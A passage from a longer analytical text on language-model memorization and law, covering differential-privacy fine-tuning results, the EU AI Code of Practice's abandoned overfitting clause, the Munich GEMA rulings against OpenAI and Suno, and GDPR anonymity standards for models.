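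Long documents raise a similar problem. The first Harry Potter novel, at about 106,000 tokens, would fill a little over a hundred sequences. A sentence that occurs once in the book is as well protected as it would be in a shorter document, since it lies in one sequence, or two if it crosses a boundary. But anything that recurs throughout the book is less protected. Similarly, if a patient's diagnosis appears in ten sequences of a long medical record, it gets the same protection as a passage with ten copies.

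The same goes for a person whose forum posts end up in hundreds of sequences. Sinha and McKenna say that user-level DP, which treats everything one person wrote as a single unit, would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom. Developers can rarely tell this for web text, and a larger unit needs more noise for the same ε.

### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

Because DP pretraining is so demanding, many developers apply DP only when they fine-tune an ordinary model on private data. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that this practice can create "a false sense of security", because fine-tuning with DP doesn't erase what the model memorized earlier.

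Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, confirmed this with Pythia 1B. They fine-tuned the model with DP at several values of ε and counted how many passages from its original training data it could still recall verbatim. With most fine-tuning methods, the count often stayed above 460. Only prefix tuning, which trains a short set of extra inputs and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged, brought it slightly lower, to about 430 at the very strict setting of ε = 0.1. Similarly, in the GPT-J experiment, private fine-tuning hardly affected what the model had learned in pretraining.

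The fine-tuning data aren't necessarily safe either. At ε = 8, Marek and colleagues' strongest membership attack had an average AUC of 0.73 on data unlike the pretraining data and 0.78 on similar data, compared with nearly 1 without DP. Similar data leaked about as much whether or not the model had been pretrained on the same documents. This leakage doesn't violate the guarantee, which at ε = 8 allows adding or removing one training example to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000.

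Their recommendation to use an ε below 0.1 has weaker support. They report average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64 at ε = 0.1, but a guarantee that strict should limit any attack's AUC to about 0.55 at most if the training examples and the unseen ones are otherwise alike. Either the two groups differed in some other way or the privacy accounting was wrong, so the figures don't show how much protection an ε of 0.1 gives.

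DP pretraining doesn't guarantee privacy for data that a developer adds later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, it reproduced 45.8% of the email addresses and phone numbers that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data. The other three models reproduced more. Fine-tuning VaultGemma with DP stopped it from reproducing the addresses and numbers, but its accuracy on the three-way sentence test fell to 32.4%, which is no better than guessing.

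## The overfitting clause in the EU Code of Practice and the Munich copyright rulings

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes what this policy should contain, and companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet the requirement. Independent experts chosen by the EU's AI Office published four versions of the Code between November 2024 and July 2025. The first two asked developers to avoid overfitting, but the last two don't mention it.

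### Four versions of one measure

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) proposed that signatories take reasonable measures against the risk that a product built on their model generates infringing output. It "encouraged" them to avoid overfitting and to require business customers to promise measures against repeatedly generating text identical or recognisably similar to protected works. The draft measure did not define overfitting, and it exempted small and medium-sized companies.

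Most of the early objections concerned legal scope. *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, describes a meeting where AI companies and civil society groups opposed the measure. They argued that the AI Act places this duty only on model providers, not on those who build products with the models. COMMUNIA added that output similar to a protected work doesn't always infringe copyright, since it may be a parody, a quotation or a copy for private use. In COMMUNIA's account, nobody asked whether avoiding overfitting would prevent infringing output.

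The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) turned the encouragement into a commitment. Its Measure 2.9, "Prevent copyright-related overfitting", required signatories to make best efforts to prevent overfitting, so that products built on the model would not generate infringing copies of works in the training data. Under the measure's key performance indicator, used to check compliance, signatories had to document in their copyright policy the steps they had taken to avoid overfitting. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from the documentation but not from the commitment.

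The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, March 2025) dropped the term "overfitting" and the separate indicators. Signatories would instead make reasonable efforts against memorization strong enough for a model to produce infringing output "repeatedly". The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, July 2025), mentions neither overfitting nor memorization.

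| Version | What signatories would do | Target | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Take reasonable measures, with encouragement to avoid overfitting | Overfitting | None specified |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Make best efforts to prevent overfitting | Overfitting | Documentation of the steps taken |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Memorization that leads to repeated infringing output | Description in the copyright policy |
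| Final text, July 2025 | Implement appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards | Infringing output | Description in the copyright policy |

### What a provider could have filed

Suppose the developer of a model like Llama 3.1 70B had signed the second draft. To satisfy the indicator, it could have filed:

- curves of training and validation loss;
- its regularization settings, such as weight decay and dropout rates;
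- the number of passes over the data;
- a description of its deduplication.

The training and validation loss curves would have shown little sign of overfitting, because in a single pass over the data they stay close together whatever the model memorizes. Measuring the true gap between the two losses after training would hardly help, since even 1,200 memorized novels would change it by far less than the uncertainty in the validation loss.

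The regularization settings would have been little more informative, since neither weight decay nor dropout kept the model from memorizing the planted number in *The Secret Sharer*. A developer that used no dropout, as seems common for recent large models, could have reported only its weight decay.

The last two items are more informative, because repetition increases recall. Eight passes over a small dataset would be a warning sign, and no deduplication would be a serious one. But Meta described three deduplication steps for the Llama 3 models, and Llama 3.1 70B still memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. The same filing would have covered *Sandman Slim*, of which the model memorized almost nothing, so neither author could have learned anything about their own book from it.

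A filing is evidence of low recall only if it would be less likely for a model with high recall. A small gap between training and test loss does not meet this condition in the GPT-2 models, because the gap was about the same at every size, yet the largest model memorized far more than the smallest. The indicator also required developers to report only the steps they had taken, so a developer could have fully complied without testing for recall.

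The drafters wanted measures and indicators that were hard to circumvent, and proposed to achieve this partly by "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". Overfitting was a poor proxy for infringing output, so by this principle they should not have relied on it. A better indicator would have been the results of prefix tests on a sample of protected works, with text from after the training date as a control. These tests would have cost more than filing existing settings, but for a large developer the expense would have been small compared with that of training.

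### The best case for the clause

The drafters may have used "overfitting" to mean fitting a particular protected work so closely that the model can reproduce it, rather than in the ordinary sense of a generalization gap. That gap is an average over all the model's data, so it makes little sense to call it "copyright-related". The measure's stated purpose, preventing output that copies works from the training data, also supports the narrower reading.

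Lawyers do use "overfitting" to mean memorization, as OpenAI's did in their 2024 brief against *The New York Times*. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post defending the use of copyrighted works for AI training, lists memorization and overfitting among the unintentional errors that lead to "regurgitations" in the output. On this reading, Measure 2.9 called for best efforts to prevent recall, which would have been the right target, and those efforts would include deduplication or leaving tokens out of the loss.

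The clause also had some value on the ordinary reading. Developers who fine-tune a model for many epochs on a small dataset risk overfitting, and stopping earlier would reduce recall, though the model has often already memorized text by the time its validation loss is lowest. But many companies that fine-tune models are probably small, and the second draft exempted small companies from the documentation.

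The loose reading does not solve the clause's problem, because the measure let each signatory choose its own reading. One developer could take the ordinary meaning of overfitting, report the weight decay it already used and claim best efforts, while another could take the loose meaning and spend months testing for recall of training data. The AI Office would have had no agreed definition to support an objection to the first developer's filing. The third draft fixed this by naming the property that mattered, although the word "repeatedly" left open how often a model would have to produce infringing output.

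### Why "memorisation" went too

The drafters reportedly dropped the new term because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chair gave this reason at the last plenary session, when the drafters were reconsidering the measure. The same objection would apply to "overfitting", which had appeared in two drafts.

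It isn't a strong objection. Legislation often uses technical terms and defines them where necessary, and researchers had already published tests for memorization that a definition could have used. But writing a definition would have been difficult because it would have needed a threshold, and the share of a book that counts as memorized depends heavily on it. For instance, Cooper and colleagues' two methods gave very different figures for *The Da Vinci Code*.

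The final text avoids the problem by regulating output. Signatories commit to technical safeguards that prevent their models from generating output that reproduces protected training content "in an infringing manner". Courts already know how to decide whether a given output infringes. In Cooper's terms, the Code's focus moved from memorization, a property of the model, to extraction, a property of its outputs.

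This gives developers more freedom in how they comply. A company that runs its own chatbot could presumably rely on refusals and an output filter and leave the model unchanged. This works much less well for a developer that publishes its model's parameters, since anyone can run the model without the filter and can often train away the refusals. Such a developer would have to reduce memorization during training, even though the Code no longer mentions it.

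Measure 1.5 of the final text also lets rights holders complain about individual works. Signatories commit to accept precise, substantiated complaints about breaches of the Code and to act on them within a reasonable time. An author who could extract a chapter of their novel from a model would have much stronger grounds for a complaint than one who had only a loss curve. But signing the Code doesn't protect a company from a copyright suit, since its recitals state that adherence doesn't amount to compliance with copyright law.

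### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, four months after the final Code, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour. Memorization was central to the copyright judgment, which appears in a Bavarian legal database as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

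OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics of each of the nine songs by title, then for the chorus or a verse. They used GPT-4 and customized versions of GPT-4o that they had described as experts on song lyrics, with web search switched off, so the chatbot couldn't look the lyrics up. It reproduced large parts of five songs. For the other four, it gave some passages correctly and invented others.

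OpenAI replied that GEMA had provoked the outputs by testing prompts repeatedly and by setting up the lyrics experts, and that nearly all the outputs were invented instead of recalled. To show how users can steer a model, it submitted a riddle with thirteen tasks whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court found that this example supported GEMA, because steering a model word by word is very different from asking for a song by its title.

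The court also ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. That conclusion holds even for the shortest passage it relied on, four lines of "Männer" with 15 words, or roughly 20 tokens. The passage is well under the usual fifty-token minimum, but GEMA's questions contained only the title, which is also the first word of each line. At 2.5 nats per token, a model that had never seen the lines would produce them with a probability of e^−50, or about 2 × 10⁻²². The repeated title makes the lines easier to guess, but even at 1 nat per token the probability would be only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, too low for any plausible number of attempts by GEMA's lawyers to produce them by chance.

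The evidence is weaker on how much the model had memorized. The judges wrote that training had taken the complete lyrics into the parameters, but for "36 Grad" the evidence was a correct 25-word chorus followed by an invented verse. GEMA argued that the model had memorized the full lyrics and that random sampling had caused the errors. This is possible, and could have been tested by checking the probabilities the model gave the true lyrics. The court didn't rely on such a test, and didn't need to, because it held that the chorus was protected on its own.

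The Munich judges accepted a direct comparison of lyrics and outputs where the training data are known, as they were in GEMA's case against OpenAI. Where they are not known, the judges pointed to measures of how certain the model is of its output. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), an English summary, is broader than the judgment, as it appears to treat the comparison as sufficient even without knowledge of the training data.

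### A copy in the parameters

Under German and EU law, copying a work includes fixing it in any form from which people can later perceive it, directly or with technical help. LG München I held that a model contains such a copy if it can generate recognisable lyrics from simple prompts. OpenAI had argued that nobody could point to the part of the model that holds a particular song. The court answered that locating the song isn't necessary, and compared the model with an MP3 file, which discards much of the original data, and with a type of JPEG image that scatters its information across the file.

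The judges expressly left open how memorization works. They mentioned repetition in the training data as its suspected cause and did not discuss overfitting. The size of any generalization gap in OpenAI's models was irrelevant to the outcome.

OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has objected. The court accepted that this exception covers copies made to assemble a training dataset, but held that it doesn't cover copies that remain in the finished model, because they serve no further analysis. The court also rejected a defence based on incidental use of a minor work alongside a main one, similar to the argument in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, because the training dataset is not itself a work.

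The judgment leaves little room for a defence based on efforts to prevent memorization. The court reasoned that if current technology can't prevent it, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. OpenAI's description of regurgitation as a "rare bug" counted against the company, because the judges took it as a further reason why authors who put their work online could not have expected such copying and so had not consented to it.

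Efforts to prevent memorization could in principle matter for damages, which require fault under German law. But the judges found OpenAI negligent because users of protected works must check that they have the right to use them, and because OpenAI had known about memorization since at least 2021, when Carlini and colleagues' study of GPT-2 appeared. Documenting its regularization settings would not have rebutted either reason. An output filter might not have been enough either, since the court considered that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge or full access to the parameters. A company could therefore meet the final Code's commitment on output and still infringe copyright through the model itself.

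The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and outputs, disclose the extent of the use and the revenue from it, and pay damages. It refused a six-month grace period. By then OpenAI had known of the complaint for a year and, by its own estimate, could train a new model in six months. The judgment isn't final. The case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

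### GEMA v Suno

The same court applied this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in a case against Suno, an American company whose models generate songs. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the ruling, which concerned two versions of Suno's model and six well-known musical works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the works, and it had obtained the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical protection.

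GEMA gave the model the title and lyrics of each song and an instruction about style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. It ran each prompt between four and 176 times. The outputs contained recognisable musical elements of the originals. The court found the matches too long and complex to be chance and inferred that the model had memorized the music. Suno argued that narrow prompts had caused the similarity. The court disagreed, holding that repeating an open-ended prompt doesn't steer the output.

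This evidence is weaker than the evidence in the OpenAI case. GEMA's questions to the chatbot contained no more of the lyrics than the song titles, some of which are also words or lines of the songs. The prompts to Suno included the lyrics, which constrain the music because a melody has to follow their rhythm and line lengths. Repeated attempts also make an accidental resemblance more likely. If the chance were one in 1,000 per attempt, four attempts would produce at least one resemblance 0.4% of the time and 176 attempts 16% of the time. The real chance for a long melody is probably far smaller, but it can't be calculated as simply as the chance of a string of tokens.

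It would have helped if GEMA had run a matched control, using the same number of prompts for comparable songs released after the model's training and having listeners or software judge how closely the outputs resembled them. Without a control, the case rests on the length and detail of the matches. Morrison Foerster expects the finding on repeated prompts to be a focal point on appeal. Still, 176 attempts is not many for an extraction test. Cooper and colleagues' threshold of 0.1% would include a passage that takes about 2,300 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

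Suno also argued that the AI Act protected it. The court held that the Act's requirements to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data don't replace permission from rights holders. It pointed out that, under the Code's own terms, following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. The overfitting clause would therefore not have protected a developer from a suit like GEMA's even if it had been kept in the final text. The judgment was not final in August 2026.

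### Case C-250/25

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle whether a memorized work in a model is a copy, and lawyers had hoped for guidance from its first case on generative AI. In that case, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. A court near Budapest sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

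*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November 2026 to advise the Court before it rules, treats both training questions as inadmissible. Szpunar argues that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right in this case covers. Both defendants in Munich, by contrast, accepted that the works were in their training data.

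Szpunar discusses training anyway, in case the Court disagrees. He thinks training a language model on protected works involves copying them, and he considers the finished model separately from its training, much as the Munich court did. But an Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the Court, and if the judges agree that the questions are inadmissible, they have no reason to answer them.

The rest of the opinion concerns retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches news articles from the web and uses them to write its answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports Szpunar's advice that this can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Reuters' headline, *Setback for Google* (2026), fairly describes this part of the opinion. The retrieval part has no bearing on memorization,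 since a chatbot can copy an article it has just fetched whether or not its model trained on it.

If the Court follows Szpunar, the appeal court in Munich will have to either decide without its guidance whether a memorized lyric is a copy or refer the question to Luxembourg itself. LG München I declined to refer it because it considered the law clear.

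## Overfitting as a test of anonymity under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identified or identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a language model counts as anonymous, its developer can store, publish and sell it without a legal basis under the GDPR, and nobody can demand that the developer correct or erase their details. If the model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself, and this also affects companies that build products on it.

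Developers therefore have a strong reason to show that their models are anonymous, and might offer low overfitting as evidence. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists measures against overfitting among the factors an authority may consider.

### Can a model contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, July 2024) that language models never store personal data, and gave two main reasons. First, a model handles text as tokens, so it holds only fragments of the name "Mia Müller", such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the probabilities of one following another. Second, extracting training data usually takes a targeted attack, which may be illegal or need disproportionate effort, and EU case law disregards such means of identifying people.

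The first reason would also imply that text files don't contain names. A text file stores a name as separate numbers too, but it contains the name because a computer can recover those numbers in the right order. If a model gives each successive fragment of a name a 99% probability, a computer can recover the name in much the same way.

The second reason depends on how hard the attacks are. HmbBfDI describes them as working on fine-tuned models and says that an attacker needs the training data to tell memorized text from invented text. But Carlini and colleagues extracted private individuals' contact details from GPT-2, which had not been fine-tuned, and identified the likely memorized text without access to the training data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees with HmbBfDI and argues that because most large models memorize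 some of their training data, researchers must deal with the legal consequences.

Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. The board answered on 17 December 2024 in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), rejecting a blanket rule. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

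Anonymity can also matter after unlawful training. If a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data but then makes it truly anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. Jambert and De Cicco (2025), two members of the board's secretariat, add in their presentation *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* that "the bar is high".

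### Insignificant for any data subject

Paragraph 43 of the opinion sets the standard. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data the developer used in training:

- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

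The assessment has to cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The board gives no numerical threshold.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain the standard further. The board adopted this draft on 7 July 2026 to update a 2014 opinion on anonymization. The public could comment on it until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). An "insignificant" risk can be greater than zero. People in a dataset can have different levels of protection, but the risk must be insignificant for every one of them, and an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person.

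The board does not count an attack as successful if the attacker infers the salaries of everyone in a large organization and gets one right but can't tell which. Someone attacking a language model is often better placed to tell, since unusually high probabilities help show which outputs come from the training data.

The draft also describes a way to check whether an inference depends on a person's own data. In the board's example, one version of the anonymized data is made from the full dataset and another from a copy without any of John Smith's records. An inference about Smith relies on his data if it works only on the first version, and on knowledge about people in general if it works equally well on both.

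This is nearly the comparison that defines memorization, applied to a person instead of a passage. The generalization gap averages such comparisons over the whole dataset, whereas the test in paragraph 43 depends on the worst result for any individual.

### Regularization and differential privacy

Paragraph 52 of the opinion tells authorities to examine training methods that could reduce or eliminate the chance of identifying people. It lists regularization to reduce overfitting and then, "crucially", effective privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy. The opinion thus gives differential privacy more weight than regularization, and the experiments support that weighting.

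In a collection of millions of documents, a thousand memorized ones barely change the gap, so a small gap can't rule out a single exposed person. With 10 million documents and a drop of 2.4 nats as the sign of memorization, the gap would have to be below

2.4 / 10,000,000 = 0.00000024 nats

to exclude even one memorized document. The uncertainty in the validation loss in the earlier example was about 20,000 times larger. Even a gap that small would not protect someone whose details appear in several documents, because removing one copy might change little.

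Regularization settings are even weaker evidence of anonymity than a small generalization gap, because in *The Secret Sharer*, weight decay and dropout did not reduce the exposure of a number planted in the training data. A large gap, however, is a good reason to suspect leakage, because even a crude membership inference attack can exploit it.

DP comes much closer to the standard because it limits the effect of every unit of training data, not just the average effect. The comparison in the draft guidelines removes everything about John Smith, so the privacy unit would have to be a person to match it, but VaultGemma's is a sequence.

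Whether a given ε makes the risk insignificant also depends on which facts the data contain. Even when the unit of protection is a person, ε = 2 would let an attacker become quite sure of a yes-or-no fact such as a diagnosis, though not of a nine-digit number. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who would otherwise guess the diagnosis with 50% confidence could reach at most 55%.

The opinion doesn't specify a value of ε or a privacy unit, so a developer could report using differential privacy with a guarantee too weak to offer much protection. To assess the guarantee, an authority would need both, as well as the number of units in which one person's data can appear.

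### Training data per parameter

Paragraph 58 suggests that a developer's documentation may include the ratio of training data to parameters and an analysis of how that ratio affects the model. The reasoning is that a model with few parameters relative to its training data has less room to store individual records.

Llama 3.1 70B was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which carry about 6.8 terabytes of information at 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) per token. Its 70 billion parameters take up 0.14 terabytes at 16 bits each, so the model can't contain more than about 2% of its training text word for word.

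No particular person can tell from this whether their data are in that 2%. A million nine-digit numbers need less than 4 megabytes, or about 0.003% of the space. Hamburg's commissioner makes a similar point about storage, correctly noting that nobody could fully reconstruct the training data from a model, but paragraph 43 concerns each person's data, not the whole collection.

The ratio is also a poor way to compare models trained on different data. The table lists the ratio next to the share of the first Harry Potter novel that Cooper and colleagues found they could extract.

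| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share of the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 300 billion | 25 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 2.6% |

Llama 3.1 70B had more than eight times as much data per parameter as Pythia 12B, yet it memorized nearly all of a novel that Pythia hardly recalled. Between the two Llama models, which trained on the same amount of text, recall falls as the ratio of data to parameters rises. The same holds for GPT-2, whose largest version had a twelfth as much data per parameter as the smallest and memorized far more. The ratio is therefore useful for choosing a model size for a given dataset. A low ratio is also a clear warning in fine-tuning, where a model with billions of parameters may train on only a few thousand documents.

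For this item, the opinion cites conference slides by Ricciato on synthetic data and a 2019 paper by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues. The 2019 paper is best known for showing that as models grow, their error on new data can rise and then fall again once they are large enough to fit the training data exactly. It concerns average error, not the recall of individual records, and gives no reason to expect a fixed safe ratio.

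### Tests against attacks

In paragraph 55 the EDPB asks authorities to consider how often, how widely and how well a developer has tested the model. Its examples are tests for regurgitation of training data, membership inference, reconstruction of records and inference of a person's attributes. These tests are the most direct evidence on the list because they measure what someone can get out of the model. The board cautions that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers.

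Random sampling is a second limitation. Google's test of VaultGemma, for example, could only show that the rate of recall was below about three in a million. If the training data contained one passage about each of 100 million people, up to about 300 of them could still be exposed. A developer could largely avoid this problem by searching the training data for names, addresses and phone numbers and testing every passage that contains them.

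It is harder to know whether the test was strong enough. Short prompts, for instance, failed to extract most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of *Beloved*. Prefix tests also check for particular wording, but a person's address is personal data in any sentence. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) counts paraphrased personal data as memorization in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, which ran until August 2025.

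Membership inference can matter even when extraction fails, as in the earlier example of the hospital's patients. But the strong attack by Hayes and colleagues needed 128 reference models and a large pool of similar documents, so an authority might reasonably decide that few people would use it against a large model.

In its 2026 draft, however, the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and money that re-identification takes, and recommends reassessing anonymized data periodically. It also takes into account attackers who ignore the law, if there is concrete evidence that the law won't deter them, which weakens Hamburg's argument about illegal means.

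Refusals and output filters don't settle whether a model is anonymous either. Under paragraph 44, authorities should consider direct access to the model, which anyone has once a developer publishes the parameters. A model that only a few employees can use may need less testing than a public one. By contrast, signatories to the final copyright Code commit to safeguards against infringing output.

### How much a developer can prove

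In paragraph 48 the EDPB states that the presence or absence of any one element is not conclusive. A developer therefore can't establish anonymity by documenting weight decay, dropout and a small gap, although the same documentation could have met the indicator in the second draft of the copyright Code. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that effective measures were in place, it may find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

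This makes the opinion considerably better than the overfitting clause in the draft Code. However, it doesn't explain that a large gap should count heavily against a claim of anonymity, while a small one should count very little in favour. An authority that used the list as a scorecard could therefore give a developer more credit for low overfitting than the research justifies.

### National guidance on overfitting

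France's data protection authority, the CNIL, comes closest to making that distinction. The CNIL (2025) announced recommendations in July on when the GDPR applies to models, and *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) sets out the method. It lists warning signs that a model may contain personal data, including overfitting, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the data, and the lack of a guarantee such as DP. Low overfitting, or even the absence of all these signs, doesn't guarantee that the model has memorized nothing, and never by itself rules out the need for attack tests.

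In one of the CNIL's examples, a developer trains a neural network to recognize household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the data have a certain appliance, the network may be much more confident about those homes than about others with the same appliance, which reveals whose data it trained on. The CNIL concludes, without relying on a measurement of overfitting, that the developer must run attack tests because the data include rare cases and the model has many parameters.

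The CNIL explains the warning signs less accurately. It says duplicates often lead to overfitting, but text duplicated in both the training and validation data can lower both losses, as the wedding sentence in C4 did. Removing rare records, as the CNIL advises, would protect the people in them, but by Feldman's argument it could also make the model less accurate for people like them.

The UK has its own version of the GDPR. In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office calls overfitting one possible cause of vulnerability to privacy attacks. The guidance says that avoiding overfitting helps but doesn't eliminate the risk, and that attacks can still succeed against models that are not overfitted. It therefore treats low overfitting as a precaution, which is fair for membership inference, but not as proof of safety.

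The ICO's audit toolkit omits that caveat. On its *Information security and integrity* page, the ICO tells organizations to ensure their models "are not vulnerable to privacy attacks through 'overfitting'". It describes overfitting as remembering particular examples instead of general patterns, which is the loose meaning of the word. An organization that used only the toolkit could report its regularization settings and assume it had dealt with the problem, although the toolkit also includes other measures against extraction.

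The German authorities' texts don't use overfitting to argue for or against the anonymity of models, and it plays no part in Hamburg's argument. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The BfDI consultation paper also says that complete anonymization of models is generally "not reliably possible" given the volume of training data. Its examples of measures against memorization are deduplication, anonymous training data, fine-tuning without personal data, and differential privacy.

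### When a model isn't anonymous

The EDPB (2026) made a similar choice in its draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, adopted on the same day as the anonymization draft. Their example of a way to limit memorization and regurgitation is deduplication. For sensitive data such as health information, which developers may scrape by accident, they call for testing, output filters and state-of-the-art resistance to privacy attacks.

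These guidelines address a different legal question. A developer whose model isn't anonymous can still comply with the GDPR, often by claiming a "legitimate interest" in processing the data. The developer must then show, among other things, that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh this interest. Measures against memorization can help show this. In one of the board's examples, a developer trains a text model only on public sources, limits memorization and regurgitation, and helps people exercise their rights. The board considers that this developer would generally pass this test.

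Deduplication helps more with this question than with paragraph 43. It greatly reduces how much training text a model reproduces but leaves some passages exposed, so it can reduce the overall effect on people without making the risk insignificant for each of them.
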